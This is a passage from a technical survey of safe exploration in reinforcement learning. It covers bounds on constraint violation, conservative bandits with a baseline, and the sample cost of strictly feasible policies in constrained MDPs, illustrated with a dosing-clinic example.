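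Leaf 1 is safe in both environments, so a learner that always went there would have no violation. The violation in this example comes from requiring the learner to earn reward, so knowing a safe choice wouldn't remove it. A safety margin wouldn't help either, since the same proof works if leaf 1 has a cost of 0. If the limit applied to a policy's expected cost, the learner could visit a leaf that might be unsafe in a few episodes and offset that with the low cost of leaf 1, but step-wise violation counts each of those visits in full.

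Xiong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the regret of algorithms with small violation. For any chosen α between 0 and 1, they construct problems on which an unconstrained learner has regret of order T^((1−α)/2), but any learner whose violation is at most of order T^(1−α) has regret of order √(HST) on at least one of them. In these problems the best state is unsafe and clearly better than the rest, so an unconstrained learner finds it quickly. The constraint rules out that state, so the learner must choose among safe states that are hard to tell apart. The extra regret comes from this harder choice, not from difficulty in learning which states are safe.

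### Why the total can also stop growing

SUCBVI, the algorithm that Xiong and colleagues propose, treats every state as safe until the observed costs show with high confidence that the state is unsafe. It also assumes that an action can lead only to states that have followed it before. In each episode, it works backwards from the last step to find which actions are safe under these assumptions, and chooses the most promising of them.

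After N visits to a state that the algorithm still treats as safe, the state's true excess over the limit is at most 2√(2 log(SK/δ)/N), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Summing this over all visits gives a total violation of order √(ST), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

Violation can also occur when an action leads to a next state not previously seen for that step, state and action, because the algorithm's plan no longer applies and the rest of the episode may be unsafe. This can happen in at most S²AH episodes, one for each combination of step, state, action and next state, and each adds at most H to the total violation. The full bound is therefore of order √(ST) + S²AH².

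A second bound applies when every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least C_gap. The algorithm needs at most 8 log(SK/δ)/d² visits to recognise that a state with excess d is unsafe, and these visits add at most 8 log(SK/δ)/d to the violation. Over all states, this gives a bound of order S/C_gap + S²AH². Xiong and colleagues describe it as independent of T, although their proof leaves a logarithm of K in it. The logarithm makes little difference in practice. With ten states, δ = 0.05 and an excess of 0.1, the bound for each state rises from about 1,530 after a million episodes to 2,630 after a trillion.

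The two bounds may seem to conflict, because one requires violation to grow like √(ST) and the other allows it to stop growing. The table compares them for S = 100, omitting constants, logarithms and the term S²AH².

| Steps T | √(ST) | S/C_gap when C_gap = 0.01 | Gap in the hardest problem, √(S/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 |

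Both upper bounds always hold, so the smaller one applies. For a fixed gap of 0.01, this bound grows until a million steps and then stays at 10,000. The lower bound uses a different problem for each T, with a gap that shrinks like √(S/T). Substituting this gap into S/C_gap gives √(ST) again. So no single problem forces the violation to grow like √(ST) forever, but for any T there is a problem whose unsafe states are still too close to the limit to recognise after T steps.

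The lower bound has no term matching S²AH², which can be very large. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, that term is 4 million, a value √(ST) reaches only when T is 160 billion. Xiong and colleagues' experiments don't test the hard case. They ran 20,000 episodes on a grid with 25 states, where every cost was 0 or 1 and the limit was 0.5, so unsafe states exceeded the limit by 0.5 and were easy to recognise.

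### When a strictly safe policy exists but is unknown

If the constraint applies to a policy's expected cost, the existence of a strictly safe policy helps even if the learner has to find that policy first. Several algorithms rely on its existence to keep the total violation bounded as K grows.

The first of these is OptPess-PrimalDual, by Liu and colleagues. The learner must know the cost c0 of some strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself. In the clinic, it would know that some dose has an average side-effect cost of 0.1 but not which dose. The algorithm is primal-dual, except that in episode k it replaces the limit τ with τ − ε_k, where ε_k shrinks roughly like 1/√k. Its estimation errors shrink at a similar rate, so over K episodes the errors and the extra caution each add up to something of order √K. The caution cancels the errors, leaving a constant total violation.

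This guarantee covers only net violation. The constant grows like 1/(τ − c0)², up to a logarithmic factor. One reason is that the stricter limit may be impossible to meet until ε_k falls below τ − c0, which takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/(τ − c0)².

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* obtains a constant positive violation without requiring the learner to know a strictly safe policy or its cost in advance. The algorithm, CV-OPS, first ignores reward and looks for policies with low cost. This phase ends when the total amount by which it has stayed under the limit is clearly larger than its possible errors. The algorithm then takes a random mixture of the policies it has used so far, which is strictly safe with high probability, and calculates a cautious estimate of the mixture's margin. It can use this mixture and margin to obey the constraint in every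 later episode, so all the violation occurs in the first phase.

Detecting a difference of size d takes on the order of 1/d² samples, so the first phase should need on the order of 1/ζ² episodes, where ζ is the Slater margin. But the paper proves a bound of order 1/ζ⁴. According to the paper, 1/ζ² would be possible with a subroutine whose regret bound has no logarithm.

The fourth power seems to come from a loose simplification. The phase ends roughly when ζt exceeds a constant times √(t log t). For ζ = 0.1 and a constant of 1, this happens at about t = 650, while 1/ζ⁴ is 10,000. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two-phase approach and proves that with high probability every policy after the estimation phase is safe.

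FlexDOME, the algorithm in Zuo, Wang and He's *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), has no separate estimation phase. Like Liu and colleagues' algorithm, it uses a stricter limit that it gradually relaxes. But when only positive violation is counted, safe episodes can't cancel out unsafe ones, so the caution in each episode has to cover that episode's error. Zuo and colleagues show that the errors shrink at least as fast as t^(−1/6), up to logarithms. They shrink the caution at the same rate, with a constant in front large enough that every policy is safe after some point. The total positive violation is constant except for powers of log K.

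This much caution reduces reward. FlexDOME's regret bound is of order K^(5/6), where K is the number of episodes. For a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000, while √K is 1,000. The regret counts only episodes that earn less than the best permitted policy, so unsafe episodes with high rewards can't offset them. In return, the policies themselves converge, not just their average.

FlexDOME's learner doesn't know a strictly safe policy, but it needs the Slater margin as an input, both to limit the penalty for violations and to set the amount of caution. The constant can also be enormous. For the clinic, with one state, three doses, ζ = 0.2 and 95% confidence, the extra caution in the paper's formulas falls to ζ/2 only after about 10²¹ patients. Until then, the proof allows the largest possible violation for every patient. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the caution by 10⁻⁵ in their experiments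 to make the algorithm less conservative. Violation stayed near zero, but the theorem doesn't cover this version.

Other algorithms have a positive violation of order √K. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) achieves this with CPD-PO, a primal-dual method that takes ζ as an input. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) achieves it even if no policy is strictly safe.

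| Algorithm | What the learner must know about the margin | Violation measured | Bound on violation | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost c0 of some strictly safe policy | Net | Constant | √K |
| CV-OPS | Only that ζ is above 0 | Positive | Constant | √K |
| FlexDOME | ζ | Positive | Constant, up to logarithms | K^(5/6), with no offsetting |
| CPD-PO | ζ | Positive | √K | √K, with no offsetting |
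| Algorithm in *Beyond Slater's Condition* | Nothing | Positive | √K | √K |

### How the constant must depend on the margin

A literature search in October 2026 found no published lower bound showing how the constant violation must grow as ζ shrinks. Related theorems cover other quantities. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* proves that small violation forces regret to grow as the margin shrinks. A lower bound in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) concerns algorithms that obey the constraint in every episode.

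An argument with two environments shows that some dependence on ζ is unavoidable. Suppose the clinic has two untried drugs, one with a cost ζ below the limit and the other with a cost 2ζ above it. The environments differ only in which drug is which, and the clinic doesn't know which environment it is in. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected cost ζ/2 above the limit. Whatever policy the clinic chooses for a patient, its violations in the two environments add up to at least ζ.

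Each patient adds 4.5ζ² to the divergence between the environments, so the divergence is at most 0.5 after 1/(9ζ²) patients. Until then, the observations in the two environments are so similar that the expected violations, summed across both, are at least ζ/2 per patient. The total positive violation in one of the environments is therefore at least 1/(36ζ), which is about 2.8 for ζ = 0.01 and 28 for ζ = 0.001. Unlike the bound for step-wise violation, this bound applies to every algorithm, even one that ignores reward.

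This leaves a gap between 1/ζ and the upper bounds, which grow at least as fast as 1/ζ². Part of the gap may come from overcounting violations in the upper bounds. The analysis of CV-OPS counts the largest possible violation for every episode of the first phase, although a learner should recognise a policy far above the limit much sooner than one just above it.

The same argument shows why a constant violation is possible only for a fixed margin. If ζ = 1/(3√K), the clinic can't reliably tell the drugs apart within K patients, and the bound becomes √K/12. An algorithm that has to work for every margin, however small, will therefore have a positive violation of order √K on some problems. The algorithm in *Beyond Slater's Condition* achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

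## The cost of never falling far below a baseline

Conservative exploration constrains the reward itself, whereas the lower bounds on violation concerned a separate cost, such as side effects. The reward must never fall far below what a default policy would have earned. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

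In their model, the learner has a default arm with mean reward μ0 and K alternatives with unknown means between 0 and 1. After every round t, the expected rewards of the arms it has chosen so far must add up to at least (1 − α)μ0t, where α is the baseline slack. The learner knows μ0, which is reasonable if the default has been in use for years.

### The exploration budget

Wu and colleagues define the budget as the amount by which the total exceeds this minimum. When the learner plays the default arm, its total rises by μ0 and the minimum rises by (1 − α)μ0, so the budget grows by αμ0. Playing an alternative with mean μ changes the budget by μ − (1 − α)μ0, which is negative if the alternative is much worse than the default.

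In the clinic whose default is the medium dose (benefit 0.6), with α = 0.1, each patient on the default adds 0.06 to the budget. A patient on the low dose (benefit 0.4) uses up 0.14, and a patient on a worthless dose uses up 0.54, which is what nine patients on the default add. The high dose (benefit 0.8) would add 0.26, so the clinic could give it to everybody. But the clinic can't tell in advance which doses add to the budget, so before it tries any other dose, it has to save enough to cover a worthless one.

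### How regret grows as the slack shrinks

Theorem 9 of Wu and colleagues applies to any learner whose expected total reward over n rounds is at least (1 − α)μ0n, whatever the alternatives' means are. For every such learner, there is an environment in which its expected regret is at least

max{ K / ((16e + 8)αμ0), √(Kn) / √(16e + 8) }.

The constant 16e + 8 is about 51.5, and its square root is about 7.2. The first term comes from the safety constraint and doesn't depend on n. The second is the ordinary √(Kn) regret of a bandit with no constraint.

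The theorem also requires both μ0 and 1 − μ0 to be at least √(K/n) times the larger of 1/(2√α) and √(e + ½) (about 1.8). This leaves room above and below μ0 for the means the proof gives to the alternatives.

For a clinic with four untested drugs, 10,000 patients and a default drug with a benefit of 0.5, the ordinary term is 200/7.18, or about 28. The safety term is about 0.155/α.

| Slack α | Permitted total loss αμ0n | Safety term | Ordinary term | Lower bound on regret |
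|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 1.6 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.0056 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 155 | 28 | 155 |
| 0.0004 | 2 | 388 | 28 | 388 |

The safety term overtakes the ordinary one only when α falls below about 0.0056. At that point the permitted loss is also 28, and this is no coincidence. Any learner has to lose about that much to explore, so a constraint that permits a larger loss hardly gets in the way. (The table stops at α = 0.0004 because the theorem's condition fails below that value.)

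For a fixed α, the constraint matters less as n grows, since the ordinary term keeps growing and the safety term doesn't. With α = 0.001, the safety term is larger for roughly the first 310,000 patients. With α = 0.1, the ordinary term is larger at every horizon the theorem covers.

This changes if α shrinks as the horizon lengthens. With α = n^(−a), the safety term is Kn^a/(51.5μ0), which outgrows √n whenever a is above ½. With a = ¾, the clinic with 10,000 patients has a slack of 0.001 and a safety term of 155. A clinic with a million patients has a slack of about 0.00003 and a safety term of about 4,900, against an ordinary term of 279. At a = 1, the permitted loss αμ0n is the same however many patients there are, so the learner can explore only a fixed amount. Wu and colleagues call this case "trivially hard".

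### Why a small budget hides a better arm

The proof of the safety term again uses environments that look alike. For the clinic with α = 0.001, the permitted loss over 10,000 patients is 5. The proof sets Δ = K/(4αμ0n), which is 0.2 here. In the base environment, all four alternatives have a benefit of 0.3, so the default drug is the best choice. There are also four other environments, in each of which one of the alternatives has a benefit of 0.7 instead. The proof then derives a contradiction:

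1. In the base environment, each patient on an alternative loses 0.2 compared with the default. The constraint permits an expected loss of 5, so at most 25 patients can receive an alternative, on average.
2. Suppose the learner's expected regret is below 155 in every environment. Where alternative i has a benefit of 0.7, every other choice loses at least 0.2, so on average fewer than 777 patients can receive anything other than drug i.
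3. The number of patients on drug i must therefore differ greatly between the two environments. In the base environment, it is at most 50 with probability at least ½. In environment i, it is at most 50 with probability below 8%.
4. The learner can behave this differently only if its observations of drug i distinguish the two environments. Benefits of 0.3 and 0.7 give a divergence of 0.08 per patient, and the total has to be more than 0.5. So more than 6.25 patients must receive drug i in the base environment, on average.
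5. The same is true of all four alternatives, which makes more than 25 patients altogether. But the constraint permits at most 25.

The learner's regret must therefore reach at least 155 in one of the five environments. A few dozen trials would be enough to find the better drug, but the constraint rules out those trials because they would be wasted if all four drugs were bad.

The proof uses the constraint only in step 1, and only as a condition on the total after the last round, so the same lower bound holds for a learner that may fall far behind at first as long as it catches up by the end. In the base environment, no arm earns more than the default, so no arm would help the learner catch up.

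In practice the timing matters. Wu and colleagues ran simulations with a default mean of 0.5 and alternatives of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm that controls only the final total, had low regret because it could explore early, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds.

### The same trade-off as a frontier

Unbalanced MOSS comes from *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015). Lattimore measures a learner's worst-case regret over all environments against each arm separately, not just against the best one, and asks the more general question of which combinations of these regrets are achievable. If the worst-case regret against one arm is B, then the worst-case regret against some other arm is at least of order nK/B.

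A baseline constraint is a limit on the regret against the default arm, with B = αμ0n. Substituting this into nK/B gives K/(αμ0), which is the safety term in Theorem 9. In the clinic's table, the permitted loss times the safety term is Kn/51.5, or about 777, in every row, so halving the permitted loss doubles the regret that the learner has to risk elsewhere. Wu and colleagues note that their theorem almost follows from the earlier nK/B result, but theirs is stronger because it holds even if the learner knows μ0.

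Lattimore proves that, over n rounds, an algorithm can keep its regret relative to each arm i within a limit B_i, up to constant factors, when each B_i is at least the sum of n/B_j over all the other arms (or at least n, if that is smaller). If all K limits are equal, this gives the usual √(n(K−1)). With five arms, 10,000 rounds and a limit of 10 for the baseline arm, the other four limits have to be about 4,000 each if they are equal.

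Unbalanced MOSS reaches these limits by subtracting B_i/n from arm i's upper confidence bound before it compares the arms. In this example, the penalty is 0.4 for each alternative and 0.001 for the default. An alternative that beats the default by less than 0.4 may never overcome its penalty, and the algorithm then loses up to 0.4 per round, or 4,000 in total, by missing it. The guarantee is much looser than these figures because it includes a constant factor of 252.

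The trade-off is so harsh because a bandit learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. If the clinic could also see how each patient would have done on every other drug, it could stay on the default and still learn about the alternatives. In that setting, a learner can keep its regret against one chosen action constant with almost no increase in its regret against the rest. Lattimore shows that in a bandit, constant worst-case regret against even one arm forces linear regret against all the others.

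A baseline that explores avoids part of this problem. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which a learner that sees only the rewards of its own actions has constant expected regret against the baseline and regret close to √T against the best action. That baseline is a random policy that plays every action with positive probability, so following it gives the learner data on all of them without using any budget. The lower bounds above apply to a default that is a single arm, which reveals nothing about the other arms when played.

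### Saving first or saving as you go

The most obvious way to meet the constraint is to play the default until the budget can cover all later exploration. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. An ordinary bandit algorithm has a worst-case regret of about √(Kn) over n rounds, ignoring logarithms, and each default round adds αμ0 to the budget. BudgetFirst therefore plays the default for about √(Kn)/(αμ0) rounds before exploring. If the default is much worse than the best arm, each of these rounds adds substantial regret, and the total is about 1/(αμ0) times the ordinary regret.

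With K = 4, n = 10,000, μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, BudgetFirst has to accumulate a budget of 200 at 0.05 per round, which takes 4,000 rounds. With α = 0.01 it would need 40,000 rounds, more than the 10,000 available, so it would never explore.

Their better algorithm, Conservative UCB, saves only when it needs to. In each round it does the following:

1. It finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary algorithm would.
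2. It calculates a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be after playing this arm, using a lower confidence bound for every uncertain mean.
3. If the estimate is at least zero, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the default.

With high probability, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and has regret of order √(KnL) + KL/(αμ0), where L is a logarithmic factor. The constraint therefore adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it. With α = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, Conservative UCB adds 80 to a regret of 200, whereas BudgetFirst multiplies the 200 by about 20 in the worst case. Since the sum of two terms is at most twice the larger one, this upper bound matches the lower bound in Theorem 9 up to constants and logarithms.

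The learner doesn't need to know μ0 exactly. If it estimates μ0 as it goes, the leading constant in the detailed version of the safety term rises from 6 to 7, and the difference was also small in simulations.

BudgetFirst has such high regret because it saves too much, and saving first isn't the problem. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much a learner really needs to save. Let Δ0 be the gap between the best arm and the default. The best arm beats the required minimum by αμ0 + Δ0 in each round. If exploration has regret of at most C√t after t exploratory rounds, then it has fallen behind the minimum by at most

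C√t − (αμ0 + Δ0)t.

This shortfall rises at first, then falls once the learner finds good arms and starts to earn more than the minimum. The largest shortfall is C²/(4(αμ0 + Δ0)), however long the learning lasts. BudgetFirst saves enough to cover C√n, as if the learner never earned anything back.

For the same clinic with Δ0 = 0.1 and C = √K = 2, the shortfall peaks at 6.7 after 44 exploratory rounds. Saving 6.7 takes 133 default rounds, which add about 13 to the regret. BudgetFirst plays the default for 4,000 rounds, which would add 400. Real algorithms have larger values of C, and all these figures grow with it. This version of saving first requires the learner to know Δ0, which it usually doesn't. For that case, Yang and colleagues give an algorithm that checks a pessimistic estimate of the budget in each round, as Conservative UCB does, and prove that it has the same rate up to logarithmic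 factors.

### When the default is already good

If the default is nearly as good as the best arm, a round on the default loses very little, so the price of safety ought to be small. Wu and colleagues make this argument from a more detailed bound on the regret of Conservative UCB. Its main safety term is

(6L/(αμ0)) × Σ Δ0 / max{Δ_i, Δ0 − Δ_i},

where Δ_i is the gap between the best arm and alternative i. A clearly inferior alternative adds about Δ0/Δ_i to the sum, which is small if the default is good.

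But the sum also includes the best arm, which has Δ_i = 0 and so contributes exactly 1, however good the default is. With the means from their simulation, the sum is 2.5. If the default's mean were 0.59 instead of 0.5, the sum would be 1.15, and the best arm would account for most of it. So this bound is at least 6L/(αμ0) unless the default is itself the best arm.

The analysis by Yang and colleagues removes this floor. The learner needs at most C²/(4(αμ0 + Δ0)) of savings, earns αμ0 of it per default round, and loses Δ0 in each of those rounds. With C² of order K, the cost is of order

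KΔ0 / (αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)).

If Δ0 is much larger than αμ0, this is about K/(αμ0), as in Theorem 9. It goes to zero as Δ0 does. A better default requires more rounds of the default, because the best arm then makes up the shortfall more slowly, but each of those rounds loses so much less reward relative to the best arm that the total loss still falls. In the simulated problem with α = 0.1, raising the default's mean from 0.5 to 0.59 reduces the expression from about 53 to about 10.

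No algorithm can improve on this expression by more than constant and logarithmic factors in the worst case. The two lower bounds agree where both apply. In Wu and colleagues' hard environments, Δ0 is much larger than αμ0, so the extra factor Δ0/(αμ0 + Δ0) is above 0.9.

### Linear bandits and Markov decision processes

Yang and colleagues prove their lower bound without constructing new hard problems. They start from any lower bound of the form ξ√T for learning without a constraint, and turn it into a lower bound for conservative learning:

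max{ ξ√T, ξ²Δ0 / (αV0(αV0 + Δ0)) },

up to a constant factor. Here V0 is the expected total reward of the default policy in one episode, and T is the number of episodes, which has to be large enough for the learner to finish saving.

The proof has two cases, depending on how often the learner runs the default. Each run adds Δ0 to its regret, so if it runs the default at least ξ²/(αV0(αV0 + Δ0)) times, its regret is already as large as the bound. Otherwise, in the episodes where it runs something else, it behaves like an unconstrained learner, so on some problem its regret after t of them is at least ξ√t. At t = ξ²/(4(αV0 + Δ0)²), its reward from these episodes is below the required minimum by at least ξ²/(4(αV0 + Δ0)). Only the default can make up this shortfall, at αV0 per episode, so the learner must have run it at least a quarter as many times as the first case requires, which makes its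 regret at least a quarter of the bound.

The proof assumes that the hard problem has the stated gap Δ0. In a bandit, it is easy to set this gap by raising or lowering all the alternatives' means together, within the permitted range of rewards.

The table shows the results for four settings. F stands for Δ0/(αV0(αV0 + Δ0)), and d is the number of features in a linear model. The upper bounds leave out logarithms.

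| Setting | Ordinary lower bound | Extra lower bound for safety | Extra regret in the upper bound of Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with A arms | √(AT) | A × F | A × F |
| Linear bandit | d√T | d² × F | d² × F |
| MDP with S states, A actions and H steps | √(SAH³T) | SAH³ × F | SAH³ × F |
| MDP with linear structure | √(d²H³T) | d²H³ × F | d³H⁴ × F |

For linear bandits, the lower bound shows that earlier algorithms were already close to the best possible rate. One of these is CLUCB, from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016). Its regret is that of an ordinary linear bandit algorithm plus a separate term for caution, and its rate is the same when the default's reward is unknown. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) gives an algorithm with the same regret guarantee and lower regret in experiments.

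*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proved regret of order √T for MDPs, but Yang and colleagues list its safety term as S²AH⁵ × F. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of SH², which is 1,000 for an MDP with ten states and ten steps per episode. Their own algorithm removes this factor.

The safety term can be much larger in an MDP than in a bandit. Suppose there are ten states, four actions and ten steps, and the default earns 5 per episode while the best policy earns 6. With α = 0.1, the safety term is 40,000/(0.5 × 1.5), or about 53,000, before constants, and it exceeds the ordinary term for about the first 71,000 episodes. For a bandit with four arms and the same V0, Δ0 and α, the safety term would be about 5. The MDP's term is larger because the learner has many more state-action pairs to explore and the safety term is proportional to ξ² rather than ξ.

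These MDP results depend on the strong assumption that choosing the default gives the learner a fixed reward and ends the episode at once, so the learner finds out nothing about the environment. A real default policy would visit some of the same states as the alternatives and provide data about transitions and rewards. For example, a clinic that follows its usual treatment still learns how often patients become severely ill on it. The lower bound doesn't rule out more efficient learning in such cases.

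### When an adversary chooses the rewards

In the adversarial bandit setting, the rewards of the alternatives can follow any sequence instead of having fixed means. Regret then compares the learner with the single arm that did best over the whole sequence. Wu and colleagues adapt an existing adversarial algorithm by playing the default whenever the budget might run out. Their bound on the extra regret is of order K/(αμ0)², up to logarithms, compared with K/(αμ0) when the means are fixed. For K = 4 and αμ0 = 0.05, these expressions equal 1,600 and 80.

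The square comes from how long the learner may have to keep returning to the default. By round t, the adversarial algorithm may have lost about √(Kt) compared with the default, while the constraint permits a loss of αμ0t. The permitted loss is certain to be larger only after about K/(αμ0)² rounds, so until then the algorithm may still have to play the default. The analysis counts a loss of 1, the largest possible, for each of these rounds.

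With fixed means, the learner can't face both many default rounds and high regret in each. If the default is much worse than the best arm, each default round adds a lot of regret, but the learner needs few of them because exploration soon earns enough reward to keep it above the baseline. If the default is almost as good as the best arm, the learner may need K/(αμ0)² default rounds, but they add almost no regret. An adversary isn't bound by a fixed gap Δ0, so the analysis has to allow for both many default rounds and high regret in each.

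Wu and colleagues did not know whether the square reflects a weakness in their algorithm, a loose analysis or a real difficulty of the adversarial setting. Lattimore gives some evidence on this with an adversarial algorithm that keeps its regret against one arm below B and its regret against the others at order nK/B, up to a logarithm. With B = αμ0n, the second bound is again K/(αμ0), without the square. But the algorithm controls only the total regret at the end. If the square is unavoidable, it must come from having to satisfy the constraint in every round, a requirement that does not change the rate when the means are fixed.

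### Counting the reward actually received

So far the constraint has applied to expected rewards, so a clinic could satisfy it and still see worse results than it permits through bad luck. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, require the total reward the learner actually receives to stay above (1 − α)μ0t in every round, with certainty. Their intended users include asset managers who have promised clients a minimum return.

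This is possible only if a single round can't go arbitrarily badly. With the normally distributed noise in the clinic examples, even an excellent drug could produce a result of −3 or worse for one patient, so no finite savings would be certain to cover the loss. Du and colleagues therefore assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also assume that the default gives a known constant reward, or at least one within a known range above zero.

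The GenCB algorithm adds up the rewards received so far and explores if that total would still meet the minimum should the next round pay nothing. Otherwise it plays the default. Suppose the default always pays 0.6, α is 0.1 and each alternative pays either 0 or 1, so the minimum is 0.54 per round. After nine default rounds the learner has 5.4, which meets the minimum for ten rounds, so it can explore. If it receives 1, its total rises to 6.4, above the eleven-round minimum of 5.94, and it can explore again. If it then receives 0, its total stays at 6.4, below the twelve-round minimum of 6.48, and it has to return to the default.

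This stricter constraint doesn't worsen the regret rate. For a given bandit problem, GenCB adds a constant to the expected regret of the ordinary algorithm it runs, whereas the safety term of Conservative UCB contains a factor that grows like log n when the permitted failure probability is 1/n. GenCB computes its budget exactly from the rewards it has received, while Conservative UCB uses pessimistic estimates of uncertain means and so plays the default more often than necessary. In simulations with 24 to 144 arms and slacks of 0.05 to 0.15, GenCB played the default less and had lower regret.

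Du and colleagues point out that the lower bound of Wu and colleagues still applies. Any learner that satisfies the constraint on received reward also satisfies the one on expected reward, because a total that never falls below the minimum can't have an average below it.

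## The cost of a final policy that breaks no constraint

In the last two sections, safety made learning harder because the learner's experiments could do harm or lose reward. A learner with a generative model can run its experiments in a simulator, where they harm nobody. But if the policy it returns must not break the constraint at all, the learner may still need far more samples than it would without a constraint. Vaswani and colleagues proved this and worked out how many more samples it needs.

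These theorems apply only to the returned policy. If the samples came from real patients instead of a simulator, the theorems would put no limit on how many patients were harmed during sampling.

### The two rates

Vaswani and colleagues write the constraint in the opposite direction from the clinic's. Each step gives a constraint reward between 0 and 1, and the expected discounted total must be at least b. A cost fits this form if the constraint reward is 1 minus the cost. Let H = 1/(1−γ) be the horizon. The total reward and total constraint reward each lie between 0 and H. The Slater margin ζ is the amount by which the safest policy's constraint total exceeds b, so it is also at most H. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities.

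Under relaxed feasibility, their algorithm needs about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the rate for unconstrained problems. The best earlier algorithm of this type, by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, needed S times as many. Under strict feasibility, their algorithm needs about SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

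The strict rate is (H/ζ)² times the relaxed one. The table gives some values for γ = 0.9 (so H = 10) and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Slater margin ζ | Strict cost divided by relaxed cost | Samples per state-action pair, relaxed | Samples per state-action pair, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 billion |

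When the margin ζ is 10, its largest possible value, strict feasibility requires no more samples than relaxed feasibility. A margin this large requires a threshold of b = 0, which every policy meets. As ζ shrinks towards zero, the number of samples needed for strict feasibility grows without limit, while the number needed for relaxed feasibility stays the same.

### How a small error becomes a large loss

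Vaswani and colleagues explain the extra factor with a two-armed bandit. Arm 1 has an expected reward of H and a constraint value of b − ζ, so always playing it breaks the constraint. Arm 2 has a reward of 0 and a constraint value of b + ζ. The best permitted policy plays each arm with probability ½. It meets the constraint exactly and has an expected reward of H/2.

Suppose the learner underestimates arm 2's constraint value by ε′ and knows everything else exactly. To meet the constraint according to this estimate, it has to play arm 2 with a probability q that satisfies

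q(b + ζ − ε′) + (1 − q)(b − ζ) = b.

The solution is q = ζ/(2ζ − ε′), or about ½ + ε′/(4ζ) when ε′ is small. The learner gives up a reward of H each time it plays arm 2 instead of arm 1, so the error reduces its expected reward by about Hε′/(4ζ). To keep this loss below ε, the learner needs an ε′ of at most 4εζ/H.

With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the learner therefore has to know the constraint value to within 0.04 if ζ = 1, and to within 0.004 if ζ = 0.1. If each observation has noise with variance 1, as in the clinic, a difference of 0.004 starts to be detectable at 62,500 samples, compared with 100 for a difference of 0.1. The ratio is 625 rather than the table's 10,000 because the table leaves out the factor of 4 in 4εζ/H.

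The learner can't avoid this loss by assuming that its estimate is too low. Suppose arm 2's constraint value is b + ζ in one environment and b + ζ − ε′ in another, and the learner has too few samples to tell them apart. If it plays the arms equally, it falls short of the constraint by ε′/2 in the second environment. To be safe in both, it has to use the more cautious mixture that the second environment requires, which unnecessarily loses about Hε′/(4ζ) in the first.

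Under relaxed feasibility, the learner can play the arms equally. With ε′ = 0.1, it falls short by at most 0.05, within the permitted 0.1. It therefore needs to know the constraint value only to an accuracy of order ε, no more than it needs for the reward.

The same reasoning gives the rate for CMDPs. To estimate a discounted total to within ε′, a learner needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)³ε′²) samples per state-action pair. Substituting ε′ = εζ(1−γ) turns this into 1/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

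### Tightening the threshold

A learner can allow for estimation errors by aiming for a stricter threshold, b + Δ. If its estimate of the constraint total is wrong by less than Δ, the policy it returns still meets the real threshold, b. However, the stricter threshold can reduce the policy's reward.

The answer depends on the Lagrange multiplier λ, which appeared earlier as the penalty per unit of cost in primal-dual algorithms. Tightening the constraint by a small amount x lowers the best achievable reward by about λ\*x, where λ\* is the optimal value of λ. In the one-visit clinic, lowering the limit on average side effects from 0.30 to 0.29 reduces the share of patients on the high dose from 50% to 45% and the average benefit from 0.70 to 0.69, so λ\* is 1. In the two-armed bandit with H = 10 and ζ = 0.1, raising the threshold by 0.01 reduces the expected reward from 5 to 4.5, so λ\* is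 50.

The exchange rate can never exceed H/ζ. Replacing the best permitted policy with the safest policy a fraction x/ζ of the time gives a mixture whose constraint total is at least b + x and whose reward is lower by at most Hx/ζ. The two-armed bandit has an exchange rate of H/(2ζ), half this bound, so it is close to the worst case.

If caution can cost H/ζ in reward for each unit of Δ, then Δ has to be of order εζ/H. The algorithm that Vaswani and colleagues propose works as follows:

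1. It draws N samples of the next state for every state-action pair and estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies.
2. It adds a tiny random amount to every reward, so that each state has a single best action.
3. It replaces b with b + Δ, where Δ = ε(1−γ)ζ/40. (This is the value in the proof. The statement of the theorem has 20 in place of 40.)
4. It runs a primal-dual method on the estimated problem. In each round it solves an ordinary MDP whose reward is the original one plus λ times the constraint reward, and then adjusts λ.
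5. It returns the equal mixture of all the policies it found in step 4.

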